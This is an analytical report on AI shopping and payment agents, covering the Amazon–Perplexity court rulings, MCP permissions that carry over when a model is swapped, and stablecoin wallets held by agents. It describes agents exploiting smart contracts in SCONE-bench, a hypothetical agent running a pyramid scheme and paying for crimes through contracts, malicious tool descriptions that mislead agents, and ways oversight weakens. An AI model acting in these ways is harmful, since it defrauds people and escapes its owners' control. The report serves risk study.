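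In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction, which applies while a case continues, barring Perplexity's agents from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. She also ordered the company to destroy the data it had collected there. According to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Wins Preliminary Injunction Against Perplexity’s Comet*, she found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered accounts "with the Amazon user’s permission but without authorization by Amazon". Under her reasoning, the customer's permission was not enough. Chesney paused the order for a week so that Perplexity could appeal. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had extended the pause until it decided the appeal, which kept the injunction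 from taking effect.

On 4 August, three Ninth Circuit judges lifted restrictions on an AI assistant's access to Amazon. The CFAA punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read this as requiring a person to do the accessing. They reasoned that the shopper was the person who accessed Amazon, because "however advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

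This conclusion depended on how Comet works, as described in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026). Comet runs on the shopper's own computer. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The judges held that receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not by itself count as entering Amazon's computers, and they rejected the California claim for the same reason.

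They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal charges. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The judges said they were not creating a legal regime for agents. They left open claims in tort (civil wrongs such as trespass) and said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. A summary on Mondaq (2026) therefore advises retailers to ban agents explicitly in their terms and to record attempts to enforce the ban. The judges also did not decide what would happen if Perplexity controlled the assistant in a way that amounted to entering Amazon's servers itself. Amazon asked for a larger panel to rehear the case, but the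 court refused on 10 September, with no judge requesting a vote.

Ten days later, Amazon began blocking Muse. Shoppers who sent it to the site saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating the conditions of use they had agreed to. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity the next day, accusing it of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that on 1 December the judge dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about Comet on iPhones and iPads proceed. The disputes over contracts and over other versions of the software are therefore unresolved.

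Amazon has widened its technical blocks. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported in September that Amazon also planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents. According to the newsletter AI Central, Amazon now blocks the agents of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity.

The August ruling makes it harder to use anti-hacking law against a company whose agent runs on the customer's computer. The same protection would presumably apply if the company put a better model behind the assistant, because the court's reasoning depends on who gives the instructions and which computers connect, and a new model changes neither. The word "currently" may leave a later court some room to decide differently.

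Muse is a harder case because it runs on a cloud computer that Meta provides. This is closer to the situation the judges declined to decide.

Contracts and technical blocks also have weaknesses. Terms of service bind the shopper who accepted them, so they offer little protection against an agent that no customer directs. A block works only if the shop can recognise the agent. Amazon could not use robots.txt, the file in which a website lists which automated visitors it admits, because Meta gave Muse no name to list. Compliance with the file is also voluntary. Meta had said that Muse's browsing would appear as the user's own activity, but Amazon still told Muse's visits apart from its customers' and has not explained how. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) argues that until Amazon explains its method, other websites cannot assume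 that they could do the same.

### Who pays for friction

Puzzles have always been hardest on people with disabilities. Blind users may get an audio version instead, but *Evaluating Existing Audio CAPTCHAs* (Bigham and Cavender, 2009), a study with more than 150 participants, found that audio puzzles were clearly harder and slower than visual ones for blind and sighted people alike. When designers make puzzles harder because models have improved, users with disabilities are likely to drop out first. They may also have the most to gain from computer-use agents, which can fill in a badly designed form for someone who cannot use a mouse. If a website blocks both the person and the agent, that person cannot use the site.

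Identity checks exclude people who have no official proof of identity, a group the World Bank estimated at about 850 million in 2023. Requiring a verified identity for every useful action would affect them much more than it would affect a criminal who can buy stolen documents.

Barriers to automation also hinder competitors. Amazon objects to Meta's Muse agent partly on security grounds, saying that it does not identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta says that the agent never sees the real ones. But Amazon also sells its own shopping agents, one of which buys from other brands' websites, and in 2025 it made more than $68 billion from advertising that depends on people looking at its pages. NDTV Profit reports that Amazon's chief executive has said the company might work with outside agents if the commercial terms are right. Blocking costs Amazon little for now because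 most people use agents to research products rather than buy them, according to The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026).

Eric Goldman, the law professor who runs the blog that published McCarthy's article, thinks website owners need a legal power to turn visitors away so that they can fend off attacks, but he expects them to claim more power than they need. If they enforce that power through contracts, people could unknowingly break the law by visiting a site whose terms they had not read.

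Shops that block agents for commercial reasons don't reliably protect against dangerous ones. A shop that blocks agents to protect its advertising may happen to keep out a dangerous one, but it has no particular reason to test how capable an agent is and will probably let an agent in once its owner offers good terms.

### Removing friction or moving it

After CAPTCHAs stopped agents that Walmart wanted as customers, the company announced a gateway in October that uses MCP to give approved agents direct access to its stock and checkout. AI Central reports that customers will be able to authorise each agent separately, and either set a spending cap or require their approval for every purchase. Agents using the gateway don't have to solve CAPTCHAs or work through web pages, but they need approval from both Walmart and the customer.

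This replaces a test of skill with a credential check, which should hold up better as models improve. It also moves the remaining friction from each purchase to the initial authorisation. One shopper might type in a code from a phone for each of 100 purchases a year, while another authorises an agent once, with a spending cap. If the model behind the agent changes in March, the first shopper would still have to approve each purchase for the rest of the year, but the second shopper's earlier authorisation would carry over to the new model.

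Agents without approval may lose access to more of the web. Since 15 September, new websites that use Cloudflare, a large network and security company, have by default blocked agents from pages that show advertisements, though owners can change this. If more sites do the same, honest developers will have a reason to seek approval, and those who prefer to avoid it will have a reason to disguise their agents as people.

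Some infrastructure removes a check altogether. An agent with the key to a stablecoin wallet can hold and send money without a bank account, so it avoids the bank's KYC check, one of the obstacles that defeated models in *RepliBench*. It may still face identity checks at a cloud provider or when someone exchanges the coins for ordinary money.

Whether friction protects people from a successor model depends on how often a service repeats its credential check and whether a change of model triggers a new one. AI Central lists Walmart's approved agents only by product, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Muse, so a new model behind the same product could inherit the approval.

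## Tool protocols and what happens when the model behind them is replaced

Walmart's gateway uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which lets a company write its tools once and offer them to agents from many developers. The first MCP tools appeared in November 2024, and the current version of the specification dates from 28 July 2026.

### From a list of tools to an action

Under MCP, two programs exchange messages. The server belongs to the service and offers the tools. The client is the part of the agent's harness that sends requests to the server. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, sets out this sequence:

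1. The client asks the server for its tools. The server returns a list that gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it expects. A weather tool, for example, expects a city name or zip code.
2. The client passes the list to the model along with the user's request.
3. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs.
4. The client may ask the user to approve the call.
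5. The client sends the call, the server acts and returns a result, and the model uses the result to decide what to do next.

Step 4 is optional, because giving a person the chance to refuse a call is a "SHOULD" in the specification rather than a "MUST". The previous version, Model Context Protocol (2025), had the same wording. The compulsory duties fall mainly on the server, which must check inputs, control access and limit how often agents call its tools.

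The July version gave servers a better way to involve a person. A server can now reply to a call by asking for more information, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. In Model Context Protocol's announcement (2026), the database company Supabase welcomes this as a way to ask users before a tool deletes data or creates a project that costs money. However, the question passes through the client, so the server cannot see who answered, and a careless operator could set its client to accept every time.

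### What a server learns about the model

Nothing in this sequence needs to change when the model is replaced. The new model gets the same list of tools, and the client sends the model's calls with the same credentials.

Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires each request to state the protocol version and the client's "capabilities", meaning the optional protocol features the client supports, not the model's abilities. The request should also give the client's name and version, but there is no standard field for the model. The protocol doesn't verify the name and version that the sender supplies, so the specification advises against using them for security decisions. Model Context Protocol's *RequestMeta*, a page for PHP programmers, adds that a server must not refuse a request because the name or version is missing. A database owner who wanted to keep out a new version of an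 agent until someone had tested it would naturally check the version number, but the specification discourages that.

One MCP feature does name the model. In "sampling", a server asks the client to have a model write something, such as a summary, and the reply includes that model's name. The first version of the protocol, Model Context Protocol (2024), already worked this way. According to a note in the protocol's C# software kit, the name lets a server adjust to the model's capabilities. But the maintainers deprecated sampling in July 2026, according to Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026). It stays in the specification for at least another year, but new software should not adopt it. The name was also weak evidence of which model runs the agent, because the client chooses the model that answers each request and can choose a different one.

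Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the differences from the November 2025 version, and none of them ties a permission to a model. Under one change, if a service moves to a different authorisation server, the system that issues credentials, the client must register again and may not reuse its old credentials. A similar rule for models would be harder to enforce, because a new authorisation server can reject credentials it did not issue, but nothing in the protocol would reveal that an old credential was being used by a new model. In late November 2026, the maintainers' list of changes for the next version had two minor entries, neither of which concerned models.

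Servers mostly decide whether to trust a client based on the organisation behind it. Under the Model Context Protocol guidance on registration, a client can identify itself with a document on its own website, and a server can choose to accept clients from web domains it trusts. A shop that accepts OpenAI's domain relies on OpenAI to choose its models well. People trust most software this way. Few bank customers inspect each update to their banking app, but those updates rarely make the app much better at planning or persuading, as replacing an agent's model can.

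Expiry limits how long a thief can use a stolen credential, but it does not prompt anyone to review the model again if the credential renews silently. Arcade, which sells software for connecting agents to services, describes a set-up in which an expired user token "just refreshes silently" so that the agent can carry on.

### How widely companies use the protocols

The maintainers report close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main MCP software kits. That figure overstates the number of users, because automated systems may download the same kit many times. The same announcement gives better evidence of real use. Honeycomb, which sells tools for monitoring software, reports that agents make nearly 20% of its customers' interactive queries. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Cloudflare also back the new version.

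WebMCP puts the tools in the shop's web page, so the shop does not need a separate server for them. According to AI Central, agents can use Shopify's checkout tools to read the checkout, fill in fields and submit an order, but the buyer must first confirm the total on the page. That check would still work if the model were replaced, as long as a person does the confirming. New orders driven by AI on Shopify grew by nearly 200% in a year, compared with about 12% for orders from ordinary search. Without the starting figure, we can't tell how many orders agents place.

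The terms of Walmart's gateway forbid agents to go beyond what the shopper intended, and agents cannot see payment information. The returns policy also covers orders where an agent fails to act as intended, so a customer can return a wrong order whichever model placed it. In October 2026, Meta and the AI company Sierra published another standard, the Personal Agent Protocol, with 35 design partners including Walmart, Shopify and Visa. Under the protocol, a personal agent signs in to a business, which decides what the agent may access.

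### What 177,000 tools can do

*How are AI agents used?* gives the best picture of what agents can do through MCP. It covers tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. The researchers found 73,338 possible servers on GitHub and in Smithery's directory of MCP servers, then used a language model to remove those that were not real MCP servers or did not clearly define their tools. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

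The language model then sorted the tools into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model's sorting 81% of the time.

| | Read data | Analyse | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of published tools | 51% | 13% | 36% |
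| Share of downloads over the whole period | 32% | 3% | 65% |

The share of downloads that went to action tools rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months, and from 21% to 71% among tools from registered companies. Most published tools still only read or analyse data, so the change is in which tools developers download. General-purpose tools, which let an agent control a browser or a whole computer, accounted for much of the increase. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

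The download figures are less reliable than the count of tools. They cover only 3,854 of the servers, and they record installations, which can happen without an agent ever calling a tool. The researchers counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server, so a server with 20 tools for clicking and typing adds 20 uses each time someone installs it. This probably exaggerates the share of general-purpose tools. The figures also leave out connections that companies set up in advance for chatbots. The researchers suggest that the figures may mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

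Most of the action tools support work of medium importance, such as administering computer systems. In more sensitive occupations, they usually handle the less sensitive parts. Medical tools, for example, process images but do not authorise prescriptions.

The growth of general-purpose tools matters more for inheritance than the total number of tools. A tool that looks up an order does the same thing for any model, but a tool that controls a browser lets a model do whatever it is able to do with a browser. A better model can therefore do more with the browser tool, even though nobody has changed it.

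### One workshop, two models

Suppose a furniture workshop has used an agent to reorder its supplies since January. In June, the company that operates the agent replaces model A with the more capable model B over a weekend. The workshop's owner does nothing, and the agent keeps all of the following.

| What the agent has | Under model A | Under model B | Granted on evidence about model A? |
|---|---|---|---|
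| Accounts with two timber suppliers | Opened with the workshop's business details | Same | No |
| The operator's signing key | Shows shops whose agent has arrived | Same | No |
| The workshop's email | Read-only in January; may send since March, because its drafts were good | May send | Yes |
| A query tool for the stock database | No restrictions, because model A only looked up stock levels | No restrictions | Yes |
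| Weekly spending limit | Raised from $200 to $1,000 after 56 orders without a mistake | $1,000 | Yes |
| Standing approval | No prompt for repeat orders since April | No prompt | Yes |
| Orders from a new supplier | Owner approves with a fingerprint | Same | No |

The accounts and the key depend on the identities of the workshop and the operator, which have not changed, and the fingerprint rule never depended on the model. The other four grants are based on what the owner saw model A do.

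The spending limit example shows how much evidence was lost when model B replaced model A. If model A made a mistake on a share *p* of its orders, the chance of 56 correct orders in a row would be (1 − *p*)⁵⁶. That chance falls below 5% when *p* is above about 5.2%, so the owner could be fairly confident that model A got no more than about one order in 20 wrong. The record gives no such bound for model B, which has not yet placed an order. The owner may have good reason to expect B to be better, but that reason would come from the developer's reputation and tests.

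Models also change quickly. Epoch AI counts 17 changes of leader on its capabilities index, which combines results from many tests, from February 2024 through June 2026. The median leader kept its place for about seven weeks. If the operator always used the leading model and the workshop placed eight orders a week, the owner would see about 56 orders before the next change, enough only to rule out error rates above roughly 5%. Most operators probably change models less often, since an AI company that runs its own agent uses its own models, and others may not want the work of switching. But even one change a year would leave the $1,000 limit based on the previous model's record. If model B ordered badly, it could waste $1,000 each week until someone noticed, compared with $200 under the January limit.

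### Broad permissions and unsafe suppliers

An overly broad permission can go unnoticed while a weak model is using it. The workshop's query tool, like one of the examples in the MCP specification, accepts any instruction in SQL, the standard database language. If the tool's account can also reach customer records, a model that only looks up how much oak is left will never reveal the problem. Model B might combine those records with sales data to answer a question more fully, without anyone having decided to allow it.

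Chen and colleagues distinguish the action a model selects from the permission the system uses to carry it out. For example, a request to read one number may run with permission to delete the whole table. Their survey does not measure how often such excess permission causes failures.

A malicious tool supplier can also give the agent misleading text, because the supplier writes the description that the client passes to the model. Suppliers can also attach notes on how a tool behaves, and the specification requires clients to treat these as untrusted unless they trust the server. The list of tools may change after a user connects to the server. The server should then notify any client that has asked for such notices, but whether the user is told depends on the client.

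*How are AI agents used?* gives a rough idea of who supplies the tools. Registered companies published only 8,469 of them, but their servers accounted for 45 million of the 78 million downloads. The other 42% came from other publishers' servers, many of which are probably harmless, though the study did not test them for safety. The share of new servers with signs of AI help in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. People may therefore be reviewing a shrinking share of the code, which is a reason for concern but not evidence that the tools are worse.

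A stronger model might be better at noticing a suspicious tool description. If a supplier did fool it, the harm could be greater, because the model could do more with the email account and the database.

### What release tests can and cannot cover

Developers test new models before release. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns even as it launched its dots. Such a delay protects every agent that would otherwise have received the model. An owner who refused every new model would still have to deal with the old one's mistakes.

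A better model may misuse tools less. It may be less prone to inventing tool names, which one of the small Qwen models did. MCP also lets capable models recover from errors. If a call fails, the server can return an explanation, such as that a travel date is in the past, and the model can correct the date and try again. Model B will quite possibly do better than A on ordinary mistakes from its first order.

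But the developer tests the model, not the workshop's particular mix of accounts, tools and instructions. Chen and colleagues argue that an agent's ability depends on its tools, memory and ways of recovering from errors as well as on the model, so the same model can behave well in one setting and fail in another. Reid and colleagues distinguish capability, which is success under given conditions, from reliability, which is consistent success over repeated attempts. They add that language models are sensitive to small changes in a prompt's wording. Instructions that the workshop refined over five months with model A could therefore work less well with B, even if B is better on average.

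Reid and colleagues also warn that some methods of oversight depend on properties of current models that may not last. For example, if a manager checks an agent by reading its written reasoning, a successor that reasons less openly could weaken that check and still pass every test of its shopping skills.

### Making permissions lapse

The obvious remedy is to end or reduce an agent's permissions when its model changes. Zhang and Zhang propose suspending a grant unless the new model is on an approved list, and Chan and colleagues propose giving an agent a new ID whenever its model changes. The current version of MCP includes neither rule. As far as AI Central describes them, Walmart's approvals apply to an agent rather than a model version. An operator could apply such a rule inside its own harness without telling anyone, so we can't tell from the published protocols how common the practice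 is.

Much of the necessary machinery exists:

- The harness can save the model's name with each standing approval and ask the user again when the name changes. This needs no change to MCP, because the operator knows which model it is running.
- A server may show each caller only the tools that its permissions cover. If the workshop reduced the agent's permissions on the day of the change, the server could leave the query tool off the list, and model B would never see it.
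- An operator could publish a separate identity document for each model. Services would then treat model B as a new client, and the owner would have to authorise it.
- MCP lets companies add their own fields to a request, and one of these could name the model. Like the client's name, it would be the sender's own claim, but an honest operator's claim would be enough for the workshop.

These measures depend on the operator, which has reasons not to use them. Each new approval interrupts customers and gives them a chance to leave. A model field would also spread slowly, even if MCP's maintainers made it compulsory. According to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, the TypeScript SDK keeps using the 2025 protocol unless a developer chooses the new one.

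A change of model is also hard to define. Under MCP's sampling feature, a client could choose a model by cost, speed and ability, and could use another company's model instead of the one a server suggested. Such an agent might use several models in an hour, so a permission tied to one model would lapse repeatedly. Tying the permission to a list of approved models works better, as long as someone tests each model before adding it.

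Too many approval requests would defeat their purpose. If the workshop's model changed every seven weeks and the four evidence-based grants lapsed each time, the owner would face about 30 approvals a year, or an hour's work at two minutes each. A company with 500 such agents would face about 15,000 approvals and 500 hours of work, and its staff would probably start clicking "yes" without reading the requests.

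Some permissions can be reduced without anyone's approval. The workshop's spending limit could fall back to $200 when model B replaces model A, then rise again as B builds up its own record. A large company could also give B copies of A's past orders, compare the results, and then restore the permissions for hundreds of agents with one decision. If B did something alarming before then, the company would still need a quick way to cancel B's credentials.

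Letting permissions lapse works best for narrow tools. The workshop can withdraw permission to send email and leave everything else in place, but withdrawing a tool that controls a browser removes nearly everything the agent does, so the owner will be tempted to restore it at once. General-purpose tools also gain the most reach from a better model. *How are AI agents used?* suggests that permission for these tools could depend on the context of each call, and that developers and regulators could require a person to authenticate large transfers or legal registrations. The workshop's fingerprint rule for new suppliers works this way and is one of the few protections that the June change did not weaken.

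## Card payments, stablecoins and wallets held by agents

The fingerprint rule gives the workshop's owner one chance to stop a bad payment. If the agent pays by card, the bank, the card network and the shop can also block the payment, and the owner can dispute the charge later. If the agent pays in stablecoins from a wallet whose key it holds, the owner loses most of these protections unless somebody builds substitutes.

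### Buying saw blades with a card

Suppose the agent orders $90 of saw blades through ChatGPT Wallet. The owner approves the purchase with a fingerprint, which creates a record of what the owner authorised, according to The Paypers. The shop charges the card network's token through its usual checkout, and the owner's bank can still decline the charge. If the blades arrive damaged, the owner can dispute the charge as with any other card purchase.

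OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, written for its earlier checkout system, limits each payment token to one use, a maximum amount and a set expiry time. It leaves the shop and its payment processor to handle refunds and chargebacks, in which a bank takes a disputed payment back from the shop. The company running the agent therefore has less to lose from a disputed order than the shop does, which gives shops a reason to be wary of agents even when the payment itself is secure.

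With Google's AP2, the customer signs a mandate, so a shop or bank can check what the customer approved without relying on the agent's account. In a dispute, this may help the shop more than the customer, because the signature proves the customer's approval even if they approved the wrong item.

Visa and Mastercard have their own schemes, Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay. Mastercard also wants agents to buy services for businesses. In an example from Fortune, a coffee shop authorises an agent to hire web and advertising providers for a whole campaign, so one authorisation covers several purchases.

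### Buying a price with a stablecoin

Now suppose the agent needs the current price of oak, and a data service sells each lookup for one cent over x402. The protocol takes its name from 402, a web status code for "Payment Required" that websites had hardly used. *x402 Specification v2* describes an exchange with four steps:

1. The agent asks the service's server for the price of oak.
2. The server replies that it requires payment, and states the amount and where to send it.
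3. The agent repeats its request with a signed payment authorisation attached.
4. The server has the payment settled on the blockchain and sends the price.

The authorisation names the payer, the payee, the amount and the period in which the seller can use it. It also contains a one-time number, according to Fireblocks, which sells software for managing crypto assets. The number stops the seller from using the authorisation twice, but the seller can still ask the agent to sign another.

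Sellers usually leave the fourth step to a facilitator, a company that checks the signature and submits the transfer to the blockchain but never holds the money. Cloudflare tells developers that the buyer needs only a crypto wallet, with no account or credentials to manage. The protocol doesn't require a person at any of the four steps. An operator can add a safeguard by programming the harness to ask the owner first, or by having another company hold the key and refuse unusual payments.

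Most x402 payments use USDC, a stablecoin that the company Circle issues. The two purchases differ in who can intervene:

| | Card, through ChatGPT Wallet | USDC over x402, from a wallet whose key the agent holds |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The owner, for each purchase | The agent, unless its operator adds a limit or an approval step |
| Refuse | The card network, the bank or the shop | The seller or the facilitator |
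| Freeze | The bank, by blocking the card | Circle, by freezing the coins at an address |
| Reverse | The shop, by refunding the payment, or the bank, after a dispute | The recipient, by sending the money back |

USDC is only partly permissionless, because anyone can start using it without approval but Circle can stop them later. Circle also runs a facilitator that screens the buyer and the seller before it submits a transfer. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, found that one facilitator relayed 64% of x402 payments on Base, a blockchain developed by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. That facilitator could turn away most buyers overnight, but not for long, because there are other facilitators (the study identified 30) and a seller can also submit transfers itself.

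A freeze lasts longer but is harder to target, because Circle has to identify the address before the agent spends the money, and an agent can create new addresses at almost no cost. Some coins, such as ether, have no issuer to freeze them.

### Harms that a bank card would not allow

Marino and Juels (2026) argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* that four properties of blockchains make agents with crypto wallets dangerous in ways that agents with ordinary money are not. No bank or government controls a blockchain (sovereignty), nobody can change its records (immutability), and its users appear under addresses rather than names (pseudonymity). Strangers can also do business without trusting each other, because a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain, pays out automatically when someone meets its conditions.

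Marino and Juels derive three kinds of harm from these properties. They imagine an agent told to increase its holdings that does so by launching a pyramid scheme as a smart contract.

- Autonomy: Nobody can remove the contract, so it may go on attracting victims after its operator has shut the agent down.
- Anonymity: Investigators may be unable to link the contract to the agent, or even to tell that an agent rather than a person created it.
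- Automaticity: The agent can offer a reward for a crime through another contract. People who would not trust an anonymous employer might accept, because the contract guarantees payment.

Their evidence is mostly about how blockchains work and how human criminals have used them. Their best-known example of a real agent, Terminal of Truths, promoted a joke cryptocurrency and held some of it as the holding's value rose above $1 million, which is very different from running a pyramid scheme.

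They also overstate sovereignty. They write that accounts "can never be frozen", but note elsewhere in the paper that the issuers of USDC and Tether can freeze funds. They also acknowledge that exchanges can reveal who owns an address, that the Ethereum blockchain has undone transactions at least once, and that a contract's author can build in a way to shut it down. Their argument is strongest for smart contracts and for coins without an issuer, and weaker for the USDC payments that agents make over x402.

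Denton's answer to this kind of worry is that authorities can act where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money. Marino and Juels reply that some exchanges enforce identity rules poorly, and that an agent may not need to exchange its coins if it can spend them directly on what it wants. For now Denton seems to be right, because there is little to buy. In June 2026, Ling and colleagues examined the main catalogue of x402 services, which had about 25,000 entries on Base. Payments for all of them went to 811 addresses, and only 249 of these had ever received $10 or more.

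An agent can create its own wallet, because an address requires only a pair of cryptographic keys, which software can generate. Marino and Juels think agents could learn to use blockchains without purpose-built tools. Refusing wallets to weak agents would therefore not stop a strong successor from opening one, but the successor would still need money and sellers willing to take it. Weak agents help supply both, because users put money in their wallets and the agents' purchases give sellers a reason to accept x402. The overhang in this case consists mainly of the funds and the sellers.

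Marino and Juels want developers to test every agent's ability to use blockchains, including agents with no wallet. They also suggest spending limits, payments that need several signatures, and a check that a person has approved any unusual stablecoin transfer.

### The same contracts and better models

Researchers can put a dollar value on the harm an agent could do by attacking smart contracts, because the contracts hold money that anyone with a wallet can try to take. In late 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, built SCONE-bench from 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. They gave AI agents up to an hour to exploit each contract on a simulated blockchain.

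Ten models together exploited 207 of the contracts, but they might have read about some of the attacks during training. The researchers therefore looked separately at contracts attacked after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these, about 56%, and took up to $4.6 million in simulated money. A year earlier, models could exploit about 2% of such contracts and take about $5,000.

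These contracts had always been open to anyone, and better models took more from them in simulation. The amount taken doubled about every 1.3 months over the year, which is the kind of sudden growth that people who worry about an infrastructure overhang expect. But the contracts were not built for weak agents, and a ban on agent wallets would not have closed them.

The dollar total is a rough measure. Two flaws accounted for 92% of the money, so the trend depends heavily on them. Every contract in the benchmark had a flaw that someone had already found. Each agent also started with a million units of the blockchain's own currency, far more than a shopping agent would hold, and it is unclear how many of the attacks needed that much.

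A second test used 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each found two new ones, worth $3,694 in total. GPT-5's run cost $3,476, leaving a profit of $218, or $109 per flaw. Over four generations of Claude models, the number of tokens needed for a successful attack fell by about 70%. If the cost of GPT-5's whole search fell by the same proportion, the profit would rise to about $2,650. This is a generous assumption, because most of the money was spent on contracts where the agent found nothing.

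The models in these tests are now about a year old, so the results probably understate what current ones can do. Defenders can use the same agents to check a contract before deploying it, as the researchers recommend. This helps less with contracts already on a blockchain, because their owners may be unable to change them. The researchers could not find a way to contact the developer of one contract, and a real attacker exploited its flaw four days after the agent found it.

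### What an open ledger can show

Builders of crypto payments argue that their systems make agents easier to supervise. a16z crypto's *Agents are starting to operate real systems* notes that public ledgers record every transaction for anyone to audit. Users can also write an agent's limits into a smart contract, and those limits would still hold if the model changed. The newsletter calls for proof that an AI company cannot retrain an agent or change its instructions after deployment. Such proof would directly address inheritance, but no widely used system provides it.

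a16z crypto is the cryptocurrency arm of a venture capital firm, so it stands to gain if agents adopt these systems. It also gives a commercial reason to use them. Some new sellers consist of nothing but a server and a price list, and a card processor may struggle to judge the risk of a seller with no website or legal entity. With stablecoins, such a seller does not need a processor's approval.

The audit claim is only partly true. A ledger shows the amount, the time and the two addresses, but not who controls an address, whether the payer is an agent, or whether the seller delivered anything. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) notes that on the blockchain an x402 payment looks the same as any other authorised USDC transfer of the same type. A regulator would first have to work out which payments agents had made.

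Ling and colleagues analyzed 280 days of payments on Base, from September 2025 to June 2026. They counted transfers that passed through known facilitators, traced where the payers' money came from, and grouped addresses that appeared to belong together.

| Payments on Base | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: addresses paying themselves, or money circulating in a closed group | 21% | 54% |
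| Between addresses in one linked group | 64% | 17% |
| To an address outside any group the researchers could identify | 15% | 29% |

The headline total was 137 million payments worth $44.1 million. Ling and colleagues conclude that genuine independent spending was between $187,861, the amount that demonstrably reached a service they could name, and $20.3 million, the amount they could not show to be fictitious. That is between about $20,000 and $2.2 million a month. After removing artificial activity, a16z crypto estimates $1.6 million a month, which is within that range, though near the top. Bloomberg had reported a figure of $24 million.

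Faking payments costs very little, because facilitators pay the blockchain's fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that the fees for all 137 million payments came to about $356,000. Some indexes rank services by number of payments, which gives operators a reason to pay themselves. When the largest facilitator began charging for each payment on 1 January 2026, activity fell sharply.

Even the genuine spending may not all come from agents. Customers of services in the catalogue tended to pay at particular times of day, while the fictitious payers were active around the clock. This suggests that people were starting many of the genuine payments, though an agent that works only when its user asks would produce the same pattern.

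The study also partly supports the builders. Ling and colleagues could detect the fictitious payments because the ledger was public, and outsiders could not do the same with Visa's records. An open ledger is useful for studying a whole market after the fact, but much less useful to an owner who wants to know why an agent paid a particular seller.

### One budget and twelve models

A wallet is also of little use to an owner if the agent spends badly. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 models on the same 80 purchasing tasks with small budgets. The agents paid real USDC over x402 to simulated sellers, some of which were dishonest.

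Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each passed 79 of the 80 tasks and made no payment or budget errors. Nine of the 12 models fell for a seller's trap at least once. GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 tasks designed around such traps, and GPT-6 Luna passed two. Agents paid in 52 of the 108 cases where a seller asked them to pay again for data they had already bought. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine of these requests, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine.

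In one task, the two Claude models had each made 12 purchases at a tenth of a cent when a seller asked them to pay again for the same company filing. Opus refused and bought the filing from another seller for a cent, spending 2.2 cents in total. Sonnet paid again and spent 1.3 cents in total. Both stayed within the 2.4-cent budget, so a spending cap would not have caught Sonnet's mistake, and someone comparing only the totals would have thought Sonnet was the better buyer.

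Sonnet also passed all 27 tasks that tested whether it could stay within a budget. If the workshop's owner raised the agent's spending limit after months of orders from honest suppliers, that record would be weak evidence of how the agent would handle dishonest ones.

An operator may choose a new model for its price as well as its ability. Moving the workshop from Astra to Luna to save money would leave the agent with the same wallet and much worse judgement. Chen, Hsieh and Fu recommend granting spending authority according to each model's measured performance and checking receipts and prices before each payment. They work for BlockRun, which runs the gateway they used to reach the models, and they scored only one run of each task per model. The gap between 26 passes and two is too large to be chance, but it may not hold for larger sums or real sellers.

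### From approving purchases to setting limits

Companies plan to ask people for fewer approvals. In September 2025, OpenAI promised that users of its first checkout would confirm each step before the agent acted. Fortune (2025) wrote that it was easy to imagine users later letting ChatGPT buy things without checking back. With ChatGPT Wallet, the user approves only once, at the end. That approval is stricter but covers more of the agent's work. When OpenAI moves to limits that users approve in advance, it expects to add safeguards based on biometric checks and records of what the user authorised.

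Munday's post on the Bank of England's staff blog, *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure*, summarises a similar four-step progression that Visa describes. Agents first recommend products, then make payments that the user verifies, then pay under rules the user has set, such as a rule to renew a service when usage reaches a threshold. Finally they manage whole payments and deal with other agents. Fortune reported in June 2026 that Visa expected people to approve most purchases at first.

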